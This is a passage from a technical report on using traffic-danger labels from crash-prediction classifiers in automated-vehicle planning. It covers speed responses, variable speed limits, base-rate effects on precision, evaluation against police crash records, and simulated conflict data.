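With a continuous cost, the response grows gradually with the risk. In an invented example, the vehicle would like to travel at 100 km/h, and the planner chooses the speed v that minimises

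(100 − v)² + 0.5 × p × v²

where p is the probability that traffic ahead is collision-prone. The first term penalises delay and the second penalises speed in proportion to the danger. The best speed is 100 / (1 + 0.5p). The next table compares it with a rule that reduces speed to 80 km/h when p exceeds 0.4.

| Probability p | Fixed threshold | Continuous cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 km/h | 95 km/h |
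| 0.39 | 100 km/h | 84 km/h |
| 0.41 | 80 km/h | 83 km/h |
| 0.80 | 80 km/h | 71 km/h |

The continuous cost needs a real probability, so developers first have to correct the scores of a classifier trained on rebalanced data.

The planner also needs the score. If the traffic centre sends only "dangerous" or "safe", p can take only two values, and the speed jumps between two levels as it would with a threshold. Sending the score as well would take only a few more bytes. Developers who prefer a threshold can use two, for example by starting the cautious response above 0.45 and ending it only below 0.35, so that a score fluctuating around 0.4 does not keep changing the vehicle's speed.

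Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018), in *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, built a continuous cost into a simple planner. Their program scatters thousands of points over the stretches of road that the sensors cannot see. Each point represents a vehicle that might be there, with a random speed. The program moves every point 1.5 s into the future and treats visible vehicles in a similar way. Ten times a second, the planner chooses the acceleration a that minimises

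J₁(a) + λ × J₂(a)

J₁ measures danger by adding up e^(−r²/σ²) for all the points in the ego vehicle's path, where r is the distance from the point to the ego vehicle's future position and σ is half a car's length. A point at that position adds 1, and a point half a car's length away adds 0.37. J₂ is the difference between the vehicle's future speed and its target speed. A smaller λ makes the vehicle more cautious.

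Yu and colleagues simulated left turns across traffic at 73 real intersections around Ann Arbor, Michigan, with 2,000 random situations at each. For comparison, they ran the same planner with points only for the vehicles it could see. Including the hidden areas reduced the median collision rate from 5.40% to 1.45%. The ride also became smoother, because the more cautious vehicle slowed down in advance and mostly kept its braking below 4 m/s², while the comparison vehicle sometimes braked at the limit of 8 m/s² when a car suddenly came into view.

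Both versions used a continuous cost, so the experiment shows the benefit of allowing for unseen traffic, not of using a continuous cost instead of a threshold. The other cars kept a constant speed and never reacted, which makes collisions more likely than on a real road. A segment's label could easily be added to this planner to increase the weight of J₁ or lower the desired speed in J₂. Yu and colleagues also propose giving each intersection's simulated collision rate to the route planner, which could then avoid the intersections with the highest rates.

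A planner can also set a limit on risk and reject any path that exceeds it. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, researchers have established that both minimising and limiting risk produce safe driving. The vehicle then keeps a larger distance when the positions of other road users are less certain or when a collision would be more severe.

### Whether a safe label should reduce caution

In the invented example, the vehicle drives faster with a safe label than with no label. Without a label, it would use the overall rate of dangerous cases for p, which was 25% in the simulated M62 data, and travel at 89 km/h. With the 30-second classifier, p is about 0.54 under a dangerous label and 0.09 under a safe one, which gives speeds of 79 and 96 km/h. If a dangerous label raises the estimate above the overall rate, a safe label must lower it, because the two have to average out to that rate.

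The argument for ignoring a safe label is that wrongly adding caution only delays the vehicle, while wrongly removing it can contribute to a collision. A label could be wrong because the classifier missed the danger, a detector was broken or a message was forged. A safe label also reflects only what averages can measure, so it is not evidence that the road is free of debris or that the driver in the next lane is awake.

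A reasonable compromise is to start with the speed and gap that developers would accept on an unlabelled road. The vehicle then drives more cautiously under a dangerous label, and a later safe label only returns it to the starting speed and gap. When a label expires without a replacement, the vehicle should return to these settings gradually, since the danger may still be there. Emergency braking could become more sensitive under a dangerous label but should never become less sensitive under a safe one.

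This compromise wastes some of the information in safe labels, but the loss is small. In the example, the vehicle would travel at 89 km/h instead of 96 and take about 1.4 s longer on each safe 500 m segment. The compromise is also close to the advice of Katrakazas and colleagues to rely more on the vehicle's own sensors under a safe label, although their danger score does not follow that advice.

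### Shared positions at a blind junction

In a simulation from September 2026, Ito and Azumi measured how shared data affect a complete driving system. A simulated car driven by the open-source program Autoware approached a junction where buildings blocked the view, while another vehicle ignored the signal and entered from the side. In 50 runs, Autoware used only the car's own cameras and laser scanner. In another 50, it also received the positions and speeds of other road users from a dynamic map.

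Collisions fell from 39 of 50 runs (78%) to 20 of 50 (40%). With this number of runs, the true reduction could plausibly be 20 to 56 percentage points. The lowest time to collision (TTC) in a typical run rose from 1.16 to 1.61 s. The improvement came partly from braking earlier and partly from crossing at a different moment.

However, the map mainly turned collisions into near misses. The number of runs in which TTC fell below 3 s without a collision rose from 7 without the map to 28 with it. At most two runs with the map avoided both a collision and a TTC that low, compared with four without it.

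The map also caused new problems. Two runs with it timed out, which Ito and Azumi attribute to overcautious driving. In several others, the vehicle slowed down for a distant car that appeared only on the map, and a nearer car then drove into its path. Ito and Azumi attribute the remaining collisions mainly to the simulated drivers, who never gave way. Real drivers often would, so the percentages are not estimates for real junctions. But a vehicle that slows down because of a label could have the same kind of conflict with a nearer car. Slowing down changes when the vehicle meets other traffic, so the planner has to check the slower path for conflicts as carefully as the original one.

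The map was also better than any real one because it received exact positions directly from the simulator, with no network delay, packet loss, outdated records or sensor errors. In the Rotterdam field test, by contrast, the camera messages arrived more than a second late.

Real coverage would also be incomplete. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used recorded city traffic to estimate the risk from road users hidden from view. Its risk measure rises with relative speed, falls with the square of the distance and accumulates for as long as the road user stays hidden. When only connected vehicles benefited from shared data, the risk fell substantially only once 75 to 90% of vehicles were connected. When unconnected vehicles could also receive warnings, connecting 25% of vehicles reduced the risk more than connecting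 75% did without those warnings. These reductions are in the calculated risk measure, and the study did not use observed collisions.

Both studies test object-level data, so neither shows whether segment labels work. A "dangerous" label could have made Autoware approach the junction more slowly, but would not have revealed the car behind the building.

### Variable speed limits as a precedent

A variable speed limit is the closest existing equivalent to slowing down for a "dangerous" label. Road operators lower the limit on electronic signs when conditions get worse and raise it when they improve.

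Lee, Saccomanno and Hellinga (2004), in *Assessing Safety Benefits of Variable Speed Limits*, simulated traffic on a simple freeway segment and used a crash prediction model to estimate the risk under different speed limit strategies. Variable limits could reduce total crash potential significantly with little extra travel time. According to Hossain and colleagues, changes lasting two minutes raised crash potential because the limit changed so often, while changes lasting 5 to 10 minutes gave the greatest benefit.

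An automated vehicle that responded to every 30-second label could repeat the mistake of the two-minute strategy. It could also speed up and slow down every 18 s if dangerous and safe segments alternated along the road. The planner should therefore respond to several segments together and keep its cautious speed until the segments have been labelled safe for some distance.

Hossain and colleagues also describe a 2007 study by Abdel-Aty and others that lowered the speed limit by 15 mph over the two miles before a risky location and raised it by 15 mph over the two miles after it. This reduced crash potential most when traffic moved at moderate to high speed. In congestion, vehicles already travel below most speed limits, so lowering the limit changes little.

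Lee, Hellinga and Saccomanno (2006), in *Evaluation of variable speed limits to improve traffic safety*, lowered the speed limit whenever estimated crash potential exceeded a threshold, which is very close to acting on a "dangerous" label. Estimated crash potential fell by 5 to 17%, but the study did not compare actual crashes. It used the same model to decide when to lower the limit and to measure the effect. Since the model is based on associations, smoother traffic could improve the estimate without preventing any crashes.

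The simulations also depend on how drivers respond. Hellinga and Allaby, in *The potential for variable speed control to improve safety on urban freeways*, assumed that most drivers would obey, which they consider likely only with automated enforcement. An automated vehicle can follow its instructions exactly, but the drivers around it will comply only partially. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, cites a preliminary study of a Wyoming freeway where speeds fell by 0.47 to 0.75 mph for every 1 mph reduction in the limit. At that rate, lowering the limit by 20 mph would slow traffic by about 9 to 15 mph.

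Field results give more reason for optimism than the simulations alone. The Federal Highway Administration found that variable speed limits were associated with 34.4% fewer crashes in Wyoming and 29.2% fewer in Georgia. The estimated benefits were about 9 times the costs in Wyoming and 40 times in Georgia. In Virginia, the agency found no statistical evidence of a change, possibly because the system had been active only briefly and the researchers had little data from after it was introduced.

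In Oregon, winter crashes fell by 22% after the state introduced variable speed limits, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026). Delay fell by about 83%, and crews cleared incidents 31 minutes faster on average. Comparing winters before and after the change can't separate the effect of the limits from that of milder weather, and faster clearance may have prevented some secondary crashes.

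These results support slowing all traffic on a road in bad conditions. They are weaker evidence for slowing only one vehicle, because a lower speed limit can reduce the differences between drivers' speeds, while a single slow vehicle increases them.

Like signs, warnings inside the vehicle depend on the driver's response. Liu and colleagues report that early C-V2X deployments use dashboard and audible alerts to warn drivers about active school zones and stopped school buses. To show that such warnings improve safety, a field trial has to measure how much drivers slow down and, if the trial is large enough, whether collisions fall. Staged trials like those of Lefèvre and colleagues cannot show how many real collisions the warnings would prevent.

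### The costs of needless caution

Each unnecessary slowdown adds little time. Driving a 500 m segment at 80 km/h instead of 100 takes 4.5 s longer. The 30-second classifier labelled 22% of safe cases in the simulated data as dangerous. At that rate, a 30-minute journey of 50 km on which every segment was safe would take about 100 s longer.

The effect on other traffic is more serious. If four cars travel at 100 km/h and a fifth slows to 80, the standard deviation of their speeds rises from zero to 8.9 km/h, which makes the traffic more like the traffic that classifiers label dangerous. With enough automated vehicles on the road, slowing down in response to one "dangerous" label could help trigger the next. A driver travelling at 100 km/h, 50 m behind the slow vehicle, would also reach it in 9 s, so they would have to notice it in time to brake or change lanes.

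A gradual response reduces the risk of being hit from behind. At a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², a vehicle needs 11 s and 278 m to slow from 100 to 80 km/h, and it has room to do this when the label applies to a segment well ahead. The planner can also keep the vehicle close to the speed of surrounding traffic and rely more on a longer gap for extra safety. To lengthen the gap from 1.5 to 2.5 s at 100 km/h, the vehicle only has to travel 5 km/h slower than the car in front for 20 s.

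In dense traffic, other drivers move into a longer gap, and the vehicle has to drop back again. Longer gaps also reduce the number of vehicles a lane can carry. If every vehicle were 4 m long and kept a 1.5 s gap at 100 km/h, a lane could carry about 2,190 vehicles an hour. With 2.5 s gaps, it could carry only 1,360, and a queue would form on a busy road. Slowing everyone to 80 km/h while keeping the 1.5 s gap would reduce the flow by only 2%. A longer gap therefore suits a single vehicle in moderate traffic, while a lower speed works better when all the vehicles slow down together, for example under a variable speed limit.

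People also stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. A driver asked to take over for no apparent reason may respond more slowly the next time, and passengers may switch the function off if the car keeps slowing on an open road. Most responses to a label, such as adjusting the vehicle's speed or gap, need no alert, so developers can reserve alerts for when people have to do something.

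## Testing the labels against recorded collisions

Each wrong "dangerous" label wastes time and disturbs the surrounding traffic, so developers need to know how many labels are wrong. To find out, researchers take the traffic measured shortly before each collision in police records and check whether the classifier labels it dangerous. They then repeat the check for periods when no collision followed. The result depends heavily on errors in the records and on the choice of comparison periods.

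### Matching a collision to its traffic

Police records give the place, direction and time of a collision, and researchers have to link these to a detector. In *Exploring Transferability of Real-time Crash Prediction Models using Transfer Learning*, Man, Quddus and Theofilatos used map coordinates to match each crash on three English motorways with the nearest upstream detector for the same direction. They added data from one detector on either side of the matched detector.

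Misplacing a crash by a few hundred metres usually does little harm, because neighbouring detectors measure much the same traffic. Getting the direction wrong is worse, since one carriageway may be queueing while the other flows freely. Cai, Camarcat and colleagues (2025), in *A new spatiotemporal convolutional neural network model for short-term crash prediction*, studied crashes on the M1 in 2019. When a record lacked the direction of travel, they assigned one at random, so about half of those crashes were probably matched to traffic on the opposite carriageway. Such errors make a classifier look worse than it is, because traffic on the wrong carriageway contains no warning signs of the crash.

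Recorded times that are too late have the opposite effect, because traffic from after a crash is then treated as a warning of it. Ash (2021), in *Understanding Freeway Crashes through Data-Driven Solutions*, used police records from the Seattle area in which a single field holds the time a crash "occurred/was reported". Skipping the last five minutes before the recorded time excludes all traffic from after the crash only if the recorded time is no more than five minutes late. If two cars collide at 08:07 and the crash is recorded at 08:15, the period from 08:05 to 08:10 still includes three minutes of traffic from after the collision.

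Some researchers leave a shorter gap. In the literature review for their driving-simulator study, Katrakazas and colleagues found that a few use the last five minutes before the collision, and one team discarded only the last two and a half minutes. Moving the window back by five minutes is also a useful check. If recall drops sharply, late records may be responsible, although real warning signs would also be weaker earlier.

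Longer averaging periods make such leaks harder to avoid. Cai and colleagues divided the year into half-hours and trained their classifier on the traffic in the half-hour when each crash happened. That traffic usually includes some of the disruption the crash caused. For the test, they replaced the measured traffic with a forecast based on earlier half-hours, so the queue behind a crash can't inflate the test result. However, the classifier may still have learned partly to recognise the queues that crashes cause.

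Some collisions can't be used to test the labels because the traffic around them wasn't measured. Ash used GPS records from an estimated 1.5 to 5.5% of vehicles. One of the main comparisons could use only 443 of the 607 crashes in May 2017. Most of the others were excluded because no reporting vehicle had passed at the right place and time. Crashes on nearly empty roads are more likely to be excluded, so the results apply mainly to busier traffic.

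### Collisions missing from the records

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) cites national estimates that fewer than half of all crashes with injury or property damage in the United States are reported to the police. About a third of crashes with injuries go unreported. If a classifier correctly warned of an unreported collision, the warning would count as a false alarm when checked against police records.

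For their M1 study, Cai and colleagues used STATS19, the British database of injury collisions reported to the police. A collision that only dented two cars would count as safe traffic, along with any queue behind it. These mislabelled periods barely change the measured false alarm rate, because unreported collisions are few compared with the millions of safe periods. They have a larger effect on what the classifier learns. Minor collisions in slow traffic are probably the least likely to be reported, so the training data over-represents the conditions that precede serious ones.

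Man and colleagues discarded data from the 30 minutes after each recorded crash to keep such queues out of the safe cases. This makes the training data cleaner, but an automated vehicle also has to drive during those periods. Secondary crashes, which the Florida system predicts, happen then too, so a test that excludes these periods misses some of the most dangerous traffic.

### How the choice of comparison periods changes the result

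Ash compared the same crashes with two sets of normal traffic. One set came from the same place, weekday and hour as the crash, which gave up to four comparison periods per crash. The other came from the same place at seven random times during the month. For both sets, Ash excluded periods with a recent crash nearby and fitted the matched logistic regression described earlier.

| | Same weekday and hour | Random times |
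|---|---|---|
| Crashes used | 443 | 451 |
| Crashes and comparison periods together | 1,734 | 2,083 |
| Odds ratio for speed variation | 5.53 | 8.35 |
| Range of plausible values (95%) | 2.75 to 11.13 | 5.01 to 13.90 |
| Improvement in fit from traffic data | 35 | 130 |

An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of a crash change when a feature increases by one. Speed variation here is the standard deviation of speed divided by the mean speed. This ratio averaged about 0.4 to 0.5, so an increase of one would be very large. For a more typical increase of 0.24, the odds of a crash rise by a factor of about 1.5 with the matched periods and 1.7 with the random ones.

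The last row is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better a model fits with traffic data than without. It nearly quadrupled with the random periods, although there were only 20% more observations. Random times include nights and quiet afternoons, when traffic is faster and smoother. In one pair of data sets, the average speed just upstream was 46 mph with random times and 41 mph with matched ones. So much of the apparent improvement probably comes from distinguishing busy hours from quiet ones.

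Ash concluded from an initial set of simpler models that the choice of comparison periods did not have a very large effect. That is fair for the size of the odds ratios, whose plausible ranges overlap, but the choice does affect how easily a model separates crashes from normal traffic. For example, a researcher could make a classifier look much better just by comparing rush-hour crashes with midnight traffic.

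Random times have an advantage because vehicles drive at all hours and the classifier has to work at all of them. A fair test can therefore use every hour, as long as it also compares the classifier with a simple forecast based on place and time.

### The Athens test

The 2019 model of Katrakazas and colleagues relies on simulated data and on one classifier tested on real collisions. The real data came from the National Technical University of Athens and cover two major roads in the city, Mesogeion and Kifissias avenues, from 2006 to 2011. They include 472 collisions and 917 cases without a collision. For each case, the classifier, a Gaussian process, used average speed, volume and occupancy upstream and downstream. It estimates how likely a new case is to be dangerous from the outcomes of known cases, giving the most weight to the most similar ones.

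Katrakazas and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.95%, a recall of 68.86% and a specificity of 91.71%. These rates correspond to the following counts:

| | Labelled dangerous | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision followed | 325 | 147 | 472 |
| No collision followed | 76 | 841 | 917 |

Of the 401 alarms, 325 were correct, a precision of 81%. With samples of this size, the true recall could plausibly be between 64% and 73%, and the true specificity between 90% and 94%.

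These figures may be too high. The university supplied data for the whole hour before each collision, but Katrakazas and colleagues used only the last five minutes. If a collision was recorded a few minutes late, those five minutes would have included traffic from after it. They also don't explain how they chose the 917 comparison cases, so part of the result may reflect the time of day, as in Seattle.

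The counts also add up to all 1,389 cases, so the researchers did not report results for a separate test set. That would be acceptable if they used cross-validation, in which a program repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest until it has tested every case. If they tested the classifier on the cases it had learned from, the figures would overstate how well it performs.

### From the Athens sample to a real road

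Even if all three rates are right, the 81% applies only to a sample in which a third of the cases preceded a collision. On a real road the proportion is minute. If b is the base rate, R the recall and F the false alarm rate,

precision = R × b / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

Suppose one 5-minute period in 100,000 precedes a collision on a given segment, which is about one collision every 347 days. Over those 100,000 periods, the Athens classifier would have a 69% chance of flagging the one before the collision. It would also raise about 8,290 false alarms, because it mislabels 8.29% of safe periods. About one alarm in 12,000 would be correct. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so each segment would get about 24 false alarms a day.

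The next table applies the same recall and false alarm rate to different mixtures of cases. The ratios of 1:4 and 1:34 are the lowest and highest that Katrakazas and colleagues found in their review of matched studies.

| Collisions to non-collisions | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1:1.9 (Athens sample) | 81% |
| 1:4 | 68% |
| 1:34 | 20% |
| 1:1,000 | 1 in 121 |
| 1:64,000 (M1 in 2017) | 1 in 7,700 |
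| 1:100,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

Nothing about the classifier changes from row to row, so precision figures from studies with different ratios are not comparable.

Recorded collisions on the M1 are rare. For 2017, Man and colleagues counted 257 crash cases and 16,359,163 non-crash cases, or about one crash for every 64,000 non-crash cases. Man's thesis, *Developing transferable real-time crash prediction models for highly imbalanced data*, gives the same number of crashes but only 10 million non-crash cases, so the base rate depends partly on which data researchers keep.

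Cai and colleagues found 244 crashes from 2019. They put the share of non-crash cases at over 99.99% in the abstract and over 99.999% in the introduction. The higher figure would require more than 24 million cases, but they describe roughly 24 stretches of road in each direction, which would produce only about 840,000 half-hour periods in a year, or one crash per 3,400 periods. Those stretches run from one junction to the next, and an automated vehicle would use shorter segments. Dividing each stretch into ten segments and each half-hour into 5-minute periods would bring the rate to about one in 200,000, so one in 100,000 is realistic for segments of that length.

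Even if unreported collisions made the true number three times the recorded one, only about one alarm in 4,000 would be correct.

### What the alarms are still worth

An Athens alarm is informative even if nearly all such alarms are false. Its likelihood ratio is 0.6886 / 0.0829, or 8.3, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a collision by about eight. Given the sample size, the true factor could be between about 6.6 and 10.4. A safe label multiplies the odds by 0.34. If these rates held on a real road, 69% of collisions would happen in the 8% of periods labelled dangerous.

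Whether that is useful depends on how much delay the response causes. Suppose 100 vehicles cross a 500 m segment in five minutes, and each slows from 100 to 80 km/h whenever the label is dangerous, losing 4.5 s. Over 12,000 alarms, the delay would total about 1,500 hours. If slowing down prevented one in ten of the collisions that follow alarms, there would be 15,000 hours of delay for each collision prevented. Leaving a longer gap or postponing a lane change causes far less delay and would be easier to justify.

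For the same alarm, the 2019 model by Katrakazas and colleagues gives a 76.41% probability that the segment is dangerous, which is the average of the classifier's accuracy and recall. This happens to be close to the 81% precision in the Athens sample. If the sample had contained ten times as many safe cases, precision would have fallen to 30%, but the average would have risen to 80%, because safe cases would count for more in the accuracy figure and the classifier recognises them well. At one collision in 100,000 periods, precision would be 0.008% and the average would still be about 80%.

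Katrakazas and colleagues could reply that "dangerous" describes the traffic and does not mean that a collision will follow. Traffic can be dangerous for an hour without anyone crashing. But then the 76 false alarms in Athens may not be errors, and accuracy and recall no longer measure how well the classifier recognises danger, because both use collisions as the standard. The model needs either the probability of a collision, which is tiny, or a separate definition of danger that researchers can check.

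### What a sound test needs

A sound test uses crash and non-crash cases in their natural proportions. It should cover every segment and period in which a vehicle would receive a label, including the aftermath of crashes and times when detectors fail. If the full data set is too large, a random sample of non-crash cases is enough, as long as the researchers scale the counts back up. Man and colleagues reduced their 16.4 million non-crash cases to 500,000, so each false alarm in the sample would represent about 33 in the full data set.

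The test data should also come from a later period than the training data, because a random split like the one in the Florida study can put near-identical records of the same traffic jam in both sets. A later period also includes roadworks, new speed limits and other changes that a deployed classifier would meet. Developers have to set the threshold before they open the test data. Man and colleagues chose thresholds from the test results, picking the point where recall and specificity were equal, which slightly inflates their results.

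Cai and colleagues come closest to meeting these requirements. They trained their classifier on six months of M1 data, adjusted it on three more, and tested it on the remaining three without changing the proportion of crashes. It detected 75.3% of southbound crashes and 78.1% of northbound ones, with false alarm rates of 18.4% and 19.8%. If crashes were spread evenly over the year, the test included about 61, so recall is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way.

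This classifier would raise about nine false alarms a day on each stretch of road. When it raises an alarm, the odds of a crash are about four times the overall odds. Because there is only one crash in 3,400 half-hours, about one alarm in 860 would be correct. This result is weaker than the one from Athens but more believable.

A planner that uses probabilities needs a classifier with good calibration as well as good recall and specificity. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a classifier gives 200,000 periods a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, about 20 collisions should follow. If only two do, the predicted probability is ten times too high, even if the classifier ranks the periods perfectly. Checking calibration for rare events requires a lot of data, because a group of periods needs many collisions before its observed frequency is reliable.

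Shew, Pande and Nuworsoo acknowledge in *Transferability and robustness of real-time freeway crash risk assessment* that their neural network's output is a relative measure that depends on the mix of cases in the sample, not the probability of a crash at a given time and place. Ash makes a similar point about matched logistic regression and notes that some researchers have published tables of correct and incorrect predictions from such models anyway.

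Finally, the classifier should beat a forecast that uses only place and hour. If the busiest hours at the worst junctions made up 10% of all periods and contained 35% of collisions, alarms based on a table of past collisions would multiply the odds of a collision by about 3.5 (0.35 / 0.10), without detectors, radio or delay. Live traffic data are worth paying for only to the extent that they improve on such a table. Neither the Athens test nor the M1 test for 2019 includes this comparison.

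### Other roads and other years

Vehicles travel on many roads, but few roads have enough recorded collisions to train their own classifier. Shew and colleagues trained a neural network on northbound US-101 in San Jose, California, and applied it to the southbound side and to both directions of nearby I-880. For each crash, they drew ten comparison cases from random times and places. They measured what share of all the crashes fell within the 30% of cases that the network scored as riskiest. Random guessing would place 30% of the crashes in that group.

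The share was 58% on the original road and 44–51% on the other three, so the network kept about half to three-quarters of its advantage over guessing when it was moved to a new road. The comparison slightly favours the network, because Shew and colleagues reported the better of two versions for each road. They also mention an earlier, less promising attempt to transfer a model between two Florida freeways, I-4 and I-95.

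On US-101, false alarms were unusually common in the weekday morning peak and at the junction with I-280 and I-680, where many vehicles merge and change lanes. Shew and colleagues suggest that drivers may be more attentive in the morning peak and that the junction requires careful driving. Missed crashes were common on long, straight stretches, where a driver's own mistake at high speed may matter more than the surrounding traffic. A vehicle using these labels would be too cautious at the same junction every morning and would get little warning of crashes on long, straight stretches.

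The English results are less encouraging. Man and colleagues trained a network on M1 data from 2017 and applied it unchanged to the M1 in 2018 and to the M4 and M6 in both years. The AUC was close to 0.5, about what guessing would give. Different road layouts might explain the failure on the M4 and M6, but not on the M1 a year later. The network may have learned details of the 257 crashes in 2017 that did not recur.

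They then tried transfer learning, in which a program keeps some layers of the trained network fixed and retrains the rest on data from the new road. With thresholds chosen to make recall and specificity about equal, the results were as follows:

| New data | Recall | False alarm rate | An alarm multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, 2018 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| M4, 2017 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
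| M4, 2018 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| M6, 2017 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| M6, 2018 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2.1 |

The M1 result for 2018 is hard to accept without replication. It is far better than the original model's recall of 0.63 at a 7% false alarm rate on its own road. The paper also gives the M1 AUC as 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 in different places. *Developing transferable real-time crash prediction models for highly imbalanced data* reports that the best transferred model detected 89% of crashes at a 7% false alarm rate. Even with the figures in the table, each segment would get about 14 false alarms a day, compared with 80 to 100 on the M4 and M6.

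Transfer learning also needs recorded crashes from the new road, so it is less useful where there are few. Networks trained from scratch on each road did almost as well. A vehicle should therefore give little weight to a label from a road without local testing, and developers should repeat the test each year.

### Traffic with many automated vehicles

All the collisions in these tests happened in traffic made up almost entirely of human-driven vehicles. Rajia, Muromachi and Hossain (2024), in *Evaluation of Crash Risk during Large Scale Automated Vehicles (AVs) Deployment*, studied how crash risk might change as automated vehicles join them. They built a crash prediction model, a dynamic Bayesian network, from traffic and crash data for Route 4 of the Tokyo Metropolitan Expressway, then simulated the road with a mix of human-driven and automated vehicles. Crash risk was 11.1% lower when the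 automated vehicles drove normally and 13.1% lower when they drove cautiously.

These percentages are predictions from a model of today's traffic, and no collisions among the simulated vehicles confirmed them. They depend on the assumption that a given pattern of speed and flow is equally dangerous whether a person or an automated system is driving. That is doubtful, because the two drive differently. *Crash Risk Assessment in a Mixed Traffic Environment* (Rajia, Naka and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and human drivers in two public data sets, from Lyft and Waymo, and found significant differences in following distance, time gap and response time.

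Such differences could make old labels wrong in either direction. Dense traffic that is dangerous because people react slowly might be safe if most vehicles braked within a fraction of a second. But a few automated vehicles that brake sooner than the drivers behind them expect could cause rear-end collisions in traffic that used to be safe. The averages might be identical in both cases. Developers would have to retrain and retest their classifiers as the share of automated vehicles grows, with few collisions from the new kind of traffic to learn from.

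### From a correct label to fewer collisions

Passing every test above would not show that vehicles acting on a classifier's labels have fewer collisions. The collision it predicts usually involves other vehicles. If 100 vehicles cross the segment in five minutes and two of them collide, any one vehicle has a 2% chance of being involved, even when the alarm is correct. At the Athens rates, with one collision in 100,000 periods, an alarm raises a vehicle's estimated risk on that segment from about 1 in 5 million to 1 in 600,000.

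The response also has to address the cause. Slowing down helps a vehicle that is approaching a queue, but does little for one that a drowsy driver hits from the side. It may also replace one kind of collision with another, such as a rear-end crash.

The classifier would also be harder to test if its warnings prevented collisions. When vehicles slow down after a correct alarm and no collision happens, the alarm looks false in the records. This lowers the measured precision, and a developer who retrained the classifier on the new records would train it to label dangerous traffic as safe.

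An experiment can avoid this problem. All the vehicles in a fleet would receive and store every label, but respond only on days chosen at random. The developers could compare collisions under dangerous labels on days with and without the response. Weather, routes and software would be the same on average, so a lasting difference would be due to the response. They should also count collisions among other road users nearby, since a slow vehicle can cause a crash without being hit.

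To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in collisions, such an experiment would need about 1,500 collisions without the response and 1,340 with it. At one collision per million kilometres, the fleet would have to drive about 3 billion kilometres. Detecting a 50% reduction would take only about 49 collisions without the response and 25 with it, but nobody has evidence that a traffic label could reduce collisions that much.

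### Comparing fleets fairly

When a randomised experiment is impossible, researchers can compare the collision rate of a fleet that uses labels with that of other vehicles, but such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In January 2024, experts from universities, insurers and companies met in Washington to discuss how to evaluate automated vehicles already on the road. Some of them, including employees of the automated-vehicle companies Waymo and Cruise, then wrote the RAVE checklist of 15 recommendations.

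The most important step is to count collisions the same way for automated vehicles and human drivers. US regulators require companies to report every automated-vehicle crash that causes any property damage, injury or death. Figures for human drivers often come from police records, which miss more than half of such crashes. An automated fleet as safe as human drivers could therefore appear to crash more than twice as often. Scanlon and colleagues suggest counting only collisions that both sources record reliably, such as those in which an airbag deployed or the vehicle's speed changed by more than a set amount.

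The driving conditions must also match. A fleet that works mainly in a city centre should not be compared with drivers who spend half their time on motorways. For traffic labels, the comparison should also cover the same kinds of segments and hours, because a fleet that avoids roads labelled dangerous would have fewer collisions even if it drove no better on them. That reduction may be a real benefit of choosing safer routes, but it doesn't show that slowing down works.

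Scanlon and colleagues also recommend reporting collisions per unit of distance, with a range of uncertainty. If bias remains, they advise choosing assumptions that underestimate the automated fleet's safety. They also urge caution in drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones, since the causes often differ and a fleet with fewer scrapes in slow traffic may not have fewer high-speed collisions.

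Cicchino's 2017 study of automatic braking, cited by Scanlon and colleagues, is a good model for testing the labels. It compared police-reported crashes per insured vehicle year for vehicles with and without the technology. Vehicles with forward collision warning alone ran into the back of another vehicle 27% less often, and those with both warning and automatic braking 50% less often. Both groups had human drivers and the same reporting rules, which avoids many of the problems of comparing automated fleets with people. A similar test of traffic labels would compare two groups of the same automated vehicle, running the same software on the same roads, with only one group set to respond to the labels.

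## Using near misses when collisions are too few

Many researchers count traffic conflicts instead of waiting years for enough collisions. For *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024) filmed three junctions with traffic lights in Queensland, Australia, in daylight on four weekdays. Their software found 9,585 rear-end conflicts. Official records list 31 rear-end crashes in five years for the same junctions, weekdays and hours in fair weather.

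Conflicts also have exact times. Software calculates these times from recorded vehicle paths, so late or missing police reports do not affect the data.

The method assumes that conflicts and collisions share causes and that more conflicts mean more collisions, even if the ratio between them varies by road. Hussain and colleagues cite Hydén's safety pyramid, a hierarchy of traffic events that links conflicts to crashes. If the assumption is false, a classifier trained on conflicts learns to recognise traffic that isn't more likely to produce collisions.

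### The simulated M62 traffic

Katrakazas and colleagues relied on this assumption when they trained their 30-second classifier. They modelled 4.52 km of the M62 between junctions 25 and 26 in VISSIM, a commercial program that simulates each vehicle individually. The inputs were 15-minute traffic measurements for every day of 2012 and 2013. A second program searched the simulated paths for conflicts with a TTC below 1.3 s and a PET below 1 s. They chose 1.3 s because it is shorter than the average human reaction time, and a low PET because values near zero indicate an imminent collision.

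They ran the simulation four times. For each conflict in one run, they took 30-second averages from the nearest upstream detector, its neighbours in the same lane and a detector in the adjacent lane. The non-conflict cases came from the same detector in the other three runs, provided that no conflict occurred nearby. They repeated this with each run as the source of conflicts, which gave 7,800 conflict cases and 23,400 non-conflict cases.

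The study's design set the proportion of dangerous cases at one in four, so this figure does not reflect how often conflicts happen. The researchers also discarded a detector if another run had a conflict near it. This probably removed some of the most dangerous traffic, in which conflicts occurred run after run.

To check the simulated flows, they used the GEH statistic, a standard measure of the difference between measured and simulated traffic:

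GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

M is the measured hourly flow and C the simulated one. If M is 4,000 and C is 4,300, GEH is 4.7, just under the usual limit of 5. Official guidelines require that more than 85% of cases meet that limit and that more than 85% have travel times within 15% of the measured ones. The published failure rates correspond to seven of 53 quarter-hours in 2012 and five in 2013 for flow, and to seven and six for travel time, so the simulation passed narrowly. Katrakazas and colleagues kept the periods with a GEH between 5 and 10 and attributed the mismatch to the coarse input data.

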